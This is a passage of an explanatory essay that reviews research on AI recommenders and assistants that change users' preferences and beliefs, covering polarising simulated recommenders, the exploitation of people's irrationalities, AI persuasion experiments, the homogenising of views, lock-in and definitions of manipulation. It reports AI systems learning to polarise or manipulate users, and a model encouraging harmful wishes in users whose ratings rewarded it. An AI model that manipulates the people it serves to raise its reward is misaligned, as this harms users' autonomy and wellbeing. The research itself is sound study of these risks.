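Building systems that look only one or two steps ahead seems like an easy remedy for cases like Bob's. Researchers have disagreed about whether this works, and Carroll and colleagues explain the disagreement by separating three effects of how far ahead a system looks.

A system with a longer horizon can learn more kinds of influence. If changing someone's mind about a subject takes at least twenty conversations, a system trained on single conversations can't learn to do it. A longer horizon also gives influence more time to make up for an initial loss of reward, as it does with Bob. But some influence increases reward at first and does damage later, and only a system with a long enough horizon will take that damage into account.

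Clickbait is their example of the last effect. A misleading headline gets more engagement now, but it disappoints the user, who then trusts the recommendations less. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a good video earns 10 points from a user who trusts the site. Clickbait earns 15, but nothing shown after it earns more than 3. A system that optimizes only the next step chooses clickbait. A system that optimizes over two steps chooses a good video first, because that earns at least 20 points in total, while starting with clickbait earns at most 18.

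The short-sighted system gains nothing from the user's disillusionment, which is a by-product of its pursuit of the next click. It still has an influence incentive by the definition above, because its best policy changes what she wants. Carroll and colleagues mention that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. A platform that uses longer horizons may fix the clickbait problem but also make conversions like Bob's worthwhile for its system.

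### Recommenders in simulation

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, one of Carroll's co-authors, had made a similar argument about recommender systems in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) summarises his concern that a recommender trained by reinforcement learning might choose items for their long-term effect on the user as well as their fit with her current interests, and so change her interests and beliefs over time.

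Even recommenders that only predict the next click, as many do, can have an incentive to change their users' preferences, because making users more predictable also makes the predictions more accurate. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) call this incentive hidden if the learner behaves as though it did not exist, and revealed if training can lead the learner to act on it. They show that a hidden incentive can become revealed without anyone changing what the system is supposed to maximise.

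The researchers tested for this with a game in which an agent plays against its own previous move. An agent that cooperates loses half a point now and gains a full point at the next step. An agent trained to value only its immediate reward should therefore never cooperate, and agents given ordinary training almost never did. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and repeatedly replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best. Agents in large populations often cooperated. Each agent was still learning from its immediate reward, but selection favoured agents that gave up points now to gain more at the next step.

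This can also happen without selection. A simple Q-learning agent that ignored all future reward still cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs. It usually repeated its last move, so it was usually cooperating when the reward for its earlier cooperation arrived, and it credited that reward to its current move.

Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news recommender in which showing people an article increases their interest in its topic, and users who like what they see become more likely to return while others become less likely to. Adding population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests change faster and further. Among recommenders with the same accuracy, population-based training caused extra change only above about 60 per cent accuracy. Rotating the learners between separate copies of the environment, so that none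 of them benefited from its own earlier influence, worked well in the game but not in the recommender.

Krueger and colleagues stress that they programmed the users to change. Their finding is that a different training method increased the change. A company applies a similar kind of selection when it trains short-sighted recommenders and then keeps whichever version retains the most users over several months.

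Kasirzadeh and Evans studied a recommender that plans ahead. It makes 30 recommendations to a simulated user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. It is rewarded when the user clicks. The recommender cannot see the user's opinions, which are represented as the chance of clicking on each source. Articles from the opposing side make left-wing and right-wing users more partisan, which raises their chance of clicking on their own side's articles to at most 75 per cent.

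In a simulation, a Q-learning recommender learned a three-part strategy. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session working out their views, mostly by showing them centrist and left-wing articles. In the second quarter it mainly showed them right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on. In the second half it showed them left-wing articles and got clicks from users it had made more partisan. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It gave centrists what they already liked, because the simulation offered no way to change their preferences. The strategy also appeared with kinds of users that were not included in training.

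The trade-off is the same as in Bob's case. One of the simulated users starts with a 40 per cent chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10 per cent chance for a right-wing one. Showing her seven right-wing articles instead of left-wing ones loses the system about 2.1 expected clicks. If that were enough to raise her chance of clicking on a left-wing article to the 75 per cent limit, 15 left-wing articles would then get 5.25 more expected clicks than before.

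However, the recommender's advantage was small. Kasirzadeh and Evans compared it with a crude alternative that recommends at random for the first third of the session and then sticks to the source with the best record. The alternative got a similar number of clicks. They see this as more reason for concern, because training repeatedly produced the polarising strategy when a safer one would have got about as many clicks. But random recommendations also include articles from the opposing side, so some of the alternative's clicks may have come from polarisation too.

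### What happened on real platforms

The simulation depends on the assumption that seeing the other side's content makes people more partisan. Kasirzadeh and Evans took this assumption from research that includes a 2018 field experiment by Christopher Bail and colleagues. *Radicalization Kinetics under Algorithmic Exposure in a Stochastic Multiplex Model* (2026) calls the evidence mixed, noting that in other experiments exposure to opposing views reduced people's hostility towards the other side. If the effect is weak or varies from person to person, the strategy that worked in the simulation would be less effective for a real recommender.

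Experiments that alter real feeds have mostly found little effect on political attitudes. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of how opinions spread, describes two experiments published in 2023 from a programme that changed the feed algorithms of Facebook and Instagram. One reduced content from politically like-minded sources, and the other reduced reshared posts. Neither made people's views less polarised.

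In 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned active American users of X, formerly Twitter, to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026) reports that moving from the chronological to the algorithmic feed increased users' engagement and shifted their opinions in a conservative direction. These users became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, and 5.5 points more likely to regard the criminal investigations into Donald Trump as unacceptable.

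Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, told PsyPost that the effects on political opinions ranged from about 0.08 to 0.12 standard deviations, which is small by the usual conventions. An effect of 0.1 would move the median participant to about the 54th percentile. She added that these effects appeared after only seven weeks, whereas people have used algorithmic feeds for years. The researchers detected no change in which party people identified with. The University of St.Gallen, where Hodler works, suggests that opinions on current issues may shift more easily than deeper political identities.

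Turning the algorithm off did not have a comparable opposite effect. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues' explanation is that the algorithm promoted conservative content, which led users to follow conservative activists, and that users kept following them after it was switched off. This may also help explain the results on Facebook and Instagram. Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism* points out that earlier experiments that switched users to a chronological feed could not determine whether the algorithm had already shaped their views.

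Ranking can also make people less polarised. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five alternative ranking algorithms on consenting social media users, four of them designed to reduce polarisation. Three of the ten main outcomes that the researchers had named in advance changed significantly, including polarisation. According to the study's subtitle, polarisation fell "without sacrificing engagement". If that holds more widely, a recommender that maximises engagement has less incentive to polarise people than the simulation implies.

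The simulations show that a recommender can learn to change simulated users if a programmer has built in a way to change them. The field experiments show that changing a real feed sometimes shifts political opinions, though the effect is usually small or undetectable. They don't show that any platform's algorithm has learned to change its users to get more clicks. On X, engagement and conservative opinions both rose, but the algorithm could have promoted conservative posts because users were already inclined to click on them.

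Kasirzadeh and Evans propose a definition that would separate these explanations. A recommender exploits its influence on users if it learned to make recommendations that it would not have learned to make if recommendations did not change users' preferences. The experiments on Facebook, Instagram and X can't show whether a recommender meets this definition, because they only compared one feed with another. That would require access to the recommender's training, or a model of how users' preferences shift. Other researchers have tried to estimate these shifts and penalise them.

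### Learning what people want also reveals their weaknesses

A system that maximises clicks can also take advantage of people without changing them. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) starts from the observation that people's behaviour reflects both what they want and the mistakes they make in pursuing it. Someone who watches every episode of a series may love it or may just find cliffhangers hard to resist. Behaviour alone can't show which is true, so a system that learns values needs extra assumptions about how to interpret people's actions. These assumptions let it distinguish people's preferences from their weaknesses and learn about both.

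Gorman and Armstrong illustrate the danger with a simulated system that picks one video a day from 1,000 and scores a point if the user watches to the end. Each video has five features that people enjoy, such as its genre and storyline, and five that exploit their irrationalities, such as cliffhangers. If D is the distance between the video and the user's preferences, and E is the distance between its tricks and the ones that work on her, then

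P(watches to the end) = e^(−D² − E²)

The user gets 10 − 100 × D² points from watching and 0 from doing something else. The tricks give her nothing.

Suppose one video fits her preferences perfectly but uses tricks that don't suit her (E² = 0.8). She has a 45 per cent chance of finishing it and would get 10 points from it. Another video fits her preferences less well (D² = 0.12), but its tricks suit her better (E² = 0.12). The system recommends the second video, which she has a 79 per cent chance of finishing, although it would leave her 2 points worse off than doing something else.

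In the simulation, a system that knew everything about its users got them to finish 77 per cent of its videos and left them with an average reward of about −2.4. A system that always picked the video they would enjoy most got them to finish 46 per cent and gave them an average reward of about +3. These figures follow from the chosen formulas, so they don't estimate the harm that real recommenders do. The change over time is more informative. A system that started out knowing only people's preferences served them relatively well at first, but its recommendations became worse for them as it learned their weaknesses from which videos they finished.

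Gorman and Armstrong conclude that it is safer for a system to learn values directly than to learn people's biases and then deduce values from behaviour. But in their own model, the system that started with values learned the biases anyway. Alice's assistant, for example, could learn that she wants to eat well but gives in when she is tired. It could use this knowledge to have a healthy dinner ready on busy evenings, or to suggest burgers instead.

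### How far one conversation moves people

Current chatbots are very good at persuading people when instructed to. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared them with several groups of people in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The median conversation in the first experiment lasted 14 minutes. The table gives each group's effect, in points on the agreement scale, compared with a chat about a neutral subject.

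| Human persuaders | Their effect | How much further AI moved people |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional fundraising canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had chosen the issues, researched them in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Coaching them with the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap but did not close it. The gap disappeared when the researchers made the AI write at the length and speed of a human debater, about 50 words every minute and a half instead of nearly 300 words almost instantly. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute most of the AI's advantage to the number of factual claims it could fit into a conversation. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly linked to persuasion as accurate ones, and participants mostly could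 not tell them apart.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for professional canvassers. So the effect can extend to what people do with their own money, at least when they decide right after the conversation.

Persuasion in one sitting differs from lasting value change, and most of these effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, 2,782 people from the policy experiments answered, a median of ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor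 the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. The questions were also about particular policies and one charity, and someone can change her mind about a policy without changing what she cares about.

The permanent change that Theorem 1 assumes therefore describes a single conversation poorly. To keep Alice from worrying about her health, an assistant would probably have to bring up the subject repeatedly, and each reminder would reduce its gain unless she enjoyed hearing it. But an assistant that plans her dinners could do this every day. The users of X kept following the activists whom the algorithm had introduced to them, which suggests another way for a change to last. If Alice's assistant persuaded her to cancel her vegetable delivery and sign up for a burger subscription, the change in deliveries would keep influencing her after the effect of its arguments had faded.

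## Making people's values simpler and more predictable

A burger subscription would make Alice's dinners easier to predict as well as easier to get right. Predictability can be valuable to a learner even when it doesn't make a person's values easier to satisfy, because simpler values leave the learner less to estimate.

### What a learner gains from a predictable person

As an illustration, suppose Alice chooses every evening between lentil curry and vegetable soup, and enjoys whichever she picks equally. Her assistant predicts the choice beforehand by giving each dish a probability. A common penalty for such predictions is log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. If Alice picks curry with probability p, and nothing the assistant knows reveals on which nights, its lowest achievable average loss equals the entropy of her choice, a standard measure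 of uncertainty:

lowest average loss = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

When she picks curry 60 per cent of the time, the lowest possible loss is 0.97 bits per dinner. If the assistant nudges her to 95 per cent, perhaps by always listing curry first, the loss falls to 0.29 bits. Her enjoyment of dinner hasn't changed, but the assistant's score has improved. An assistant scored on her satisfaction would also gain from the nudge if it had to cook before she chose, because it would guess her choice correctly more often.

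The assistant could also improve its score without changing Alice. If she picks soup whenever it rains, the assistant can predict every dinner by checking the weather forecast. The formula measures only the uncertainty that remains after the assistant has used everything it knows, so the assistant can reduce its loss either by learning more about her or by changing her so that there is less to learn.

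A system has an incentive to make a person simpler only if training rewards it for predicting her and its actions can affect her. A language model's initial training on web text rewards prediction through log loss, but the text already exists, so the model can't make it easier to predict. A recommender that predicts clicks and also chooses what people see meets both conditions. Even then, Krueger and colleagues found that the training method affects whether a system learns to act on such an incentive.

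The assistant's incentive also depends on how developers calculate its score. Suppose they reward it for how much better it predicts Alice's dinners than a baseline that uses only her overall percentages. It could then gain at most 0.97 bits per dinner if her choices are varied and 0.29 if they are predictable, so it would have a reason to keep them varied.

An assistant can make someone more predictable without any reward for doing so. In the mathematical model in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, an assistant moves its estimate of a user's values a fraction λ of the way towards her real values at each step. The assistant's influence also pulls her values a fraction α of the way towards its estimate. Leaving out the model's other influences, such as friends and experience,

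new gap between values and estimate = (1 − λ − α) × old gap

If the assistant's estimate and the user's values each close a tenth of the gap between them at every step, the gap shrinks by 20 per cent per step, and half of that comes from her values changing. You therefore can't tell from the assistant's growing accuracy how much it has learned about her and how much it has changed her. In this model, people rely more on an assistant whose estimate matches their values, so they may keep using it even when the world has changed and neither the estimate nor their values fit it any more. The paper calls this a trust trap.

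### Fewer wants, fewer differences, or a number

Simplification can mean that one person comes to want fewer things, such as only three dishes instead of many. In the extreme case, a person with an electrode in her pleasure centre wants nothing but its stimulation. Simplification can also mean that people become more alike, while each still wants as many things as before. Or a measurable goal, such as a daily calorie count, can replace a rich value such as health. Evidence of one of these changes is not evidence of the others.

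Making users more alike can help a model shared by all of them without helping personal models of each user. Suppose half of a service's users always choose curry and the other half soup. A personal model of each user predicts perfectly, but a shared model that gives each dish a 50% chance for everyone has a loss of 1 bit per dinner. If all the soup eaters switch to curry, the shared model's loss can fall to zero, while the personal models do not improve.

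Recommenders usually tailor their choices to each user, so the main concern is that they narrow what one person sees and wants. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) cites randomised trials, observational studies and simulations in which recommenders created echo chambers, but also studies that found the opposite, and notes that systematic reviews have not reached a definite conclusion. A person's own choices can narrow her tastes too. Kanwal and Tran describe research in which people valued an option more after choosing it and the rejected option less, mostly when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. A recommender that repeatedly gets a person to make small choices of the same kind could strengthen a taste in this way.

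### When a measure takes the place of a value

In *Value Capture*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024) describes a couple, John and Shelley, who put their Fitbit goals first on a European holiday with friends. They skipped the opera because it involved too few steps, and cancelled dinners when they had not reached their daily goals. Nguyen doubts they ever decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship.

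In his definition, value capture happens to someone whose values are rich, subtle or still forming. She encounters an explicit version of a value in her surroundings, typically one that is simplified or expressed as a number. She adopts it unmodified, and it comes to dominate her reasoning in that part of her life. Using a number as a tool does not count as value capture. For example, a walker who counts her steps, checks after a few months whether this has made her feel better, and stops if it hasn't is still in charge of her values.

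Nguyen's main evidence comes from the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who studied what happened after *US News & World Report* began ranking American law schools. Before the rankings, applicants often asked themselves what they wanted from a legal career. Afterward, most seemed to assume the goal was to get into the highest-ranked school possible. Some were only responding to employers, who also cared about the rankings, but Espeland and Sauder concluded that a majority cared about the rankings directly.

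Someone can be captured without noticing any change in her values. In what Nguyen calls application capture, an academic still says that he cares about truth and understanding but judges each of his articles by its citations, so a survey of his values would miss the change. Capture doesn't require deception either, since people buy step counters because they want the motivation. Nguyen objects that ready-made values can't adapt to the person who adopts them. When he took up rock climbing, he was miserable trying to advance up the standard difficulty scale. He began to look for elegant climbs instead, and came home restored and happy.

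A step counter can cause value capture even though it doesn't try to learn its owner's values. A system that does try to learn them could have a reason to encourage value capture. Suppose Alice's assistant shows her a daily health score based on calories and fibre. She used to think of health as sleeping well and having the energy to go dancing. If she starts to judge her health by the score, the assistant no longer has to estimate what she means by health, because it calculates the score itself.

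### Teaching people to answer as the model expects

Designers sometimes try to make people more predictable. RLHF relies on a preference model, an assumption about how people's values determine their choices. If people choose differently, the system may learn the wrong reward function even from honest answers. The usual remedy is a better preference model, but in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to change how people answer.

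Participants compared short paths taken by a delivery vehicle on a grid. The vehicle lost a point for each move, gained one for each coin and gained 50 for reaching its goal. The partial return model of preferences assumes that people favour the path that collects more points, while the regret model assumes that they favour the path with fewer mistakes. The two models can disagree about a winning lottery ticket, for example, because it brings in money but was still a bad purchase.

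The researchers tried three interventions. In the first, they displayed each path's partial return or regret beside it. In the second, they trained participants to work out one of these quantities and judge by it. In the third, they changed only the question. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" They asked which path had better immediate outcomes, to encourage judgements by partial return, or which path reflected better decision-making, to encourage judgements by regret.

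| Intervention | People per group | Intended way of judging | Did answers fit it significantly better? | Did the system learn a better reward function? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display the quantity | 39–43 | Partial return | Yes | Yes |
| | | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Train people, same game | 10 | Partial return | Yes | No, worse |
| | | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Train people, then switch to a new game | 10 | Partial return | Yes | Yes |
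| | | Regret | No | Yes |
| Change the question | 9 | Partial return | Yes, slightly | Yes |
| | | Regret | No | Yes |

The researchers measured fit by cross-entropy, which is the log loss from the curry example averaged over people's answers, so a better fit meant more predictable answers. In several cases they made people easier to predict without changing the values behind the answers, which were the points in the game. Better fit and better learning did not always go together. Training people to judge by partial return made their answers fit the model better, but the system learned a worse reward function from them. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of recovering rewards from partial returns. Training people to judge by regret in one game and then testing them in another did not improve the fit, perhaps because the work tired them, but the system still learned more from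 their answers. With nine or ten people per group, some of these differences may be due to chance.

In a further experiment, the grid contained tunnels that led to random places. One question was meant to move people towards a third way of judging, based on how a path changed the expected final score. It had no significant effect in that direction but moved people significantly towards regret. So the wording of a question can influence raters in ways its designers did not intend.

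Influencing raters is useful training when they already have a clear judgement that the system would otherwise misread. The delivery game meets this condition because the researchers taught everyone the same points and could check what the system learned against them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they aim to change how people express their values without changing the values themselves. Their experiments can't test whether such training would also change people's own values, because participants applied points that the researchers assigned.

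The same training distorts people's values when it removes something they care about that the preference model can't represent. Alice might rate a third curry in one week lower because she likes variety. If the developers assume that a week is worth the sum of its dinners, they could train her to judge each dinner separately. Her answers would fit their model better, but the system would never learn that she likes variety. The developers have no list of correct points for her dinners to check against, so they might mistake the better fit for success. Changing the preference model instead would avoid this. In the experiment with two games, untrained people's answers fitted the regret model better than trained people's answers fitted the partial-return model.

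### What people write and think with AI suggestions

Writing assistants also suggest words to people as they are forming a view. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. One group wrote without suggestions. The others saw suggestions from GPT-3, an early large language model that the researchers had instructed to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

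Participants with an assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue its side in their writing, and the average difference was half a standard deviation. Their opinions also shifted by about 0.2 standard deviations in a survey later in the same session. Of those who had used the positive assistant, 45 per cent said social media was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who had written alone.

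Convenience explains part of the effect on the writing. People who finished in under 160 seconds moved furthest towards the assistant's side. But those who took four to six minutes, ample time for five sentences, still moved about half as far. On average, participants wrote 63 per cent of their sentences without accepting any suggestion. *Reactive Writers* (2026) points to another explanation, based on interviews with 19 writers and an analysis of 1,291 writing sessions. Writers often began to evaluate the assistant's ideas before they had finished thinking of their own, then developed what it had suggested, while still feeling in full control.

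Later work found the same kind of shift on other issues. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two preregistered experiments with 2,582 participants, whose attitudes moved towards a biased assistant's position. The issues included standardised testing, the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a Science News article on the study's publication in *Science Advances* in March 2026. Mor Naaman, who also worked on the 2023 experiment, told Scientific American that warning people before or after the task did not prevent the shift. A separate laboratory has yet to confirm the result in this line of work.

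The surveys came right after the writing, so they don't show how long the new opinions last. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the effects of most persuasive conversations with AI had largely faded months later. Some effects can last longer. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* cites a 2024 study in which short AI dialogues reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20 per cent for at least two months. Even a lasting change of opinion doesn't make someone's values simpler. Such changes make a population more uniform only if many people use assistants that favour the same opinions, and the two assistants in the 2023 experiment moved their users' opinions further apart.

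### Similar suggestions, similar work

Other experiments measure variety directly, by comparing what different people produce. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026), a preregistered study of people writing metaphors, found that writers who received ideas from an AI produced the most uniform collection. When people supplied the ideas and the AI only polished the wording, the metaphors stayed varied. Polishing can still change a text in other ways. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that language models used roughly twice as much positive and negative emotional language when they altered people's writing.

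*Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance* (2026) found that people's solutions to algorithmic programming problems were more alike when they used a language model. This was true even among correct solutions, so the loss of variety did not happen only because AI helped more people find the right answer and right answers resemble each other. The study found no such effect for system-design tasks.

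A simpler explanation is that one model gives many users the same ideas. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people using ChatGPT each had more ideas, but their ideas became more alike as a group because the model suggested similar ones to different users. Switching to another company's model may not help much, since *IDEAFix* (2026) found that models from different providers converged on similar ideas, even with prompts designed to make them more creative. Overlapping training data could produce this convergence without any model gaining from it.

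These results show that AI suggestions can make people's work more uniform, but they are only weak evidence that people's values have become simpler. A writer who accepts a suggested metaphor may still be as able to invent her own, and may care about the same things as before. To test whether people's values had changed, researchers would have to take the assistant away and check whether people's later choices and unaided work were still more alike than those of people who never had it.

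### Lock-in between models and their users

The effect could grow if developers train new models on what people say after using the old ones. Qiu and colleagues call the feared result lock-in, where one set of beliefs or values comes to dominate and persists while alternatives fade.

They illustrate the mechanism with a group of people who are trying to estimate an unknown quantity. Everyone makes noisy measurements and reports an overall belief to an AI, which combines the reports and sends the result back. Each person treats the answer as independent evidence, although it already contains her own belief. She therefore counts that belief twice, and the AI then learns from her increased confidence. The group fails to converge on the truth if

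number of people × AI's trust in each person × each person's trust in the AI > 1

A trust of 1 means treating someone else's stated belief as equal to one's own. With 100 people, lock-in requires only that both kinds of trust exceed 0.1, which the researchers call a relatively weak condition. But they note that people give each opinion less weight as a group grows, and the same may apply to an AI. If the AI gives all its users together the weight of one trusted source, group size no longer matters, and lock-in requires each user to trust the AI more than herself. The theorem also concerns a quantity with a true value, so it applies to moral values only by analogy.

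People defer to an AI to some extent. In an experiment from *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of faces looked more sad or more happy. They changed about a third of their answers when an AI disagreed and almost none when it agreed.

Qiu and colleagues then simulated the loop with 100 copies of GPT-4.1-Nano, a small language model, playing people who repeatedly consulted an authority on controversial topics. The same model played the authority, which based its views on the simulated people's views. The group converged on an extreme position on each of the four topics. The researchers had told the simulated people how far to trust the authority, so the result shows how the loop can work but not how real people respond.

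For evidence from real users, the researchers analysed a year of conversations from WildChat, a public record of 167,062 people using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through one website. They measured the variety of concepts in users' messages, focusing on those related to morality, politics or religion. Over the year, this variety fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. The researchers also tested whether the trend changed suddenly when a new model version replaced an old one. On their main measure, it turned downwards at all three switches they could test. Among the most active 1 per cent of users, all six measures of variety pointed downwards after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

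Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they don't know why the drops occurred. A new version of the chatbot may answer or refuse different questions, which could change what people ask about even if it had learned nothing from earlier users. A narrower range of messages to a chatbot also doesn't mean that people care about fewer things. The researchers suggest that AI companies could run randomised experiments on their own users. To test the loop itself, a company would have to randomly assign people to models trained with and without recent user conversations, then follow what they value outside the chat.

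## Which changes to a person's values count as manipulation

If a company found in this way that its users' values had changed, it would still have to decide whether its models had manipulated them. Teaching, friendship and therapy change people's values too. The researcher Nora Ammann calls telling acceptable changes from unacceptable ones the problem of legitimate value change.

Manipulation can't be defined as any influence on people, or as only influence that they later regret. The first definition would include a program that chooses maths exercises for students, because its whole purpose is to change what they believe. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) give this example in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* and note that the program would be useless if it didn't pursue that influence. The second definition would exclude an assistant that completely talked Alice out of caring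 about her health, because she would be glad of the change. It would also include a friend's honest recommendation of a job that turned out badly.

### Hidden influence and the guilt trip

Many definitions of manipulation start from secrecy. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2018) defines it as hidden influence that subverts another person's power to decide. Their follow-up, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, adds that online manipulators target weaknesses in how people make decisions. Secrecy matters because a person can't consent to influence she doesn't notice, and may fail to resist it. More recently, *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective hidden from the user.

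Guilt trips are a hard case for the view that manipulation is covert. Suppose Alice's assistant tells her how disappointed it will be if she cancels burger night. She may see what it is doing and give in anyway. *The Ethics of Manipulation*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists other manipulative tactics that are just as open, such as nagging and threatening to sulk. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, conclude that covertness is a good proxy for manipulation but sometimes backfires.

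Carroll, Chan and colleagues defend a stricter view. They hold that a person who notices the influence is being persuaded if they assent to it and coerced if they don't. The guilt trip fits neither category well. Coercion, as they describe it, leaves a person with one acceptable option, and Alice could still cancel burger night. They also admit that it is hard to say in general what a person must be unaware of for influence to be covert. Few people know how a recommender picks its videos, so on a strict reading nearly every recommendation would be covert.

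### Bypassing reason

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein considers influence manipulative when it doesn't sufficiently engage a person's capacity for reflection. Graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking are a hard case for this criterion because they work through fear and give most smokers no new information, yet it is far from clear that they are manipulative.

Manipulation can also work through a person's reasoning. In an example from Carroll, Chan and colleagues, a speaker who wants to keep someone off a plane tells them about recent plane crashes. The crashes all happened, and the listener draws an inference from them.

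The trickery account handles both cases better. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls it the most influential account and describes a manipulator as someone who tries to make another person believe, want or feel something the manipulator considers inappropriate. The speaker fits this description if he knows that flying is safe, but the health officials don't, because they think the fear of smoking is warranted. The account also covers the guilt trip if the manipulator thinks the guilt is undeserved.

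*Interpersonal Manipulation* argues that this account fails too. The account is particularly hard to apply to AI because it depends on what the manipulator considers appropriate. A recommender that ranks videos by expected clicks may have no view about which fears are appropriate.

### Harm

Carroll, Chan and colleagues discuss organ donation defaults as a possible case of beneficial manipulation. Registering people as donors unless they opt out greatly increases registrations, partly because changing a default takes effort. But they add that overriding someone's deliberation may itself be a harm. Susser and colleagues see the loss of autonomy as the deeper harm of online manipulation. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so researchers would need experiments to show that any autonomy was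 lost.

By one definition, an action harms a person if she would have been better off on balance without it. Applying this to Alice requires deciding whether she is better off worrying about her health or contentedly eating burgers, which was the original question. It also requires a baseline for comparison, which for a recommender could be a chronological feed, a random one, a competitor's feed or no platform at all. Some users might have become more polarised without the recommender.

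### Incentive and intent

Training incentives help predict where manipulation will arise, but they don't define it. The maths program has an incentive to change students' beliefs, which doesn't make it manipulative, and a language model can learn manipulative habits by imitating novels, without any reward for influencing people.

Requiring intent would exclude accidents, such as a harmful message that a system sends once while trying out actions at random. Carroll, Chan and colleagues attribute intent to a system if people can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They also discuss Ashton's definition, modelled on criminal law, under which a system intends a result if it has alternatives, can observe when the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it.

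The model that Williams and colleagues trained is hard to judge by this criterion. It learned to encourage harmful wishes only in users whose ratings rewarded this, but its written reasoning doesn't reliably show what it foresaw. The effect on those users would be the same whether it planned ahead or followed a habit. Some philosophers don't require full intent even from people. Baron argues that a manipulator need only intend to achieve an aim and be reckless about how they achieve it. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests inferring an AI system's intent from its designers, the purpose of the product, the user or the foreseeable effects.

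Market manipulation requires intent under US law but not under UK law. Sunstein has observed that rules against manipulation are scattered across many areas of law, which makes it hard to give a consistent legal account of manipulation.

### Approval before and after

If Alice asks a recommender to get her interested in mathematics, she has consented to its influence. But people rarely agree in advance to the ways a friend will change them, and Alice can't ask to love a dish she has never heard of. If every change needed prior approval, many unexpected but welcome changes would count as manipulation.

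Approval afterwards is even less reliable, because people also come to approve of poor options without being manipulated. The social theorist Jon Elster explored this in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach must be sour. Preferences that adjust to what is available are called adaptive preferences. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, calls the process "thinkful wishing". In this reversal of wishful thinking, people come to want the world to be as they believe it is.

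An assistant that is bad at finding fresh vegetables could benefit by failing until Alice decides she never liked them. It wouldn't have to lie or hide anything, and she would approve of the result.

Requiring approval both before and after the change would rule out the campaign against Alice's worries, but it would also rule out teaching her to love lentils if she hadn't asked for it. A weaker test is whether she would still approve if she knew how the change happened. She might still love lentils after learning that the assistant had set out to teach her to, but think again about her health if she learned that it had soothed her to get better ratings. A thorough manipulator could defeat this test by also changing what she thinks of such methods.

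### Eight answers to whose judgement counts

Developers have to decide which changes count as manipulation, because an assistant's score has to come from someone's judgement. Carroll and colleagues, whose 2024 paper introduced Bob and the conspiracy videos, compare eight objectives for a system that can change the person it serves. Most of these objectives add up scores over time, as real-time reward does, and differ mainly in which version of the person gives the scores.

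| Objective | Whose judgement counts | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step, as she is then | Rewards turning her into someone easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end, judging everything that happened | Ignores all her earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The person as she was at the start | Can stop her changing her mind, or change her in ways she comes to hate |
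| Natural-shift reward | The person she would have been at each step without the system | Doesn't aim to improve on that course, and can still change her for the worse |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, provided her preferences develop as they would have without the system | Rules out teaching, and often leaves inaction as the only option |
| Myopic reward | The person now, ignoring all later steps | Still allows harmful influence that pays at once, such as clickbait |
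| Privileged reward | One chosen version of the person | Someone has to choose the version, and serving it can still change her |
| ParetoUD | Every version of the person that the system could bring about | Often permits only inaction |

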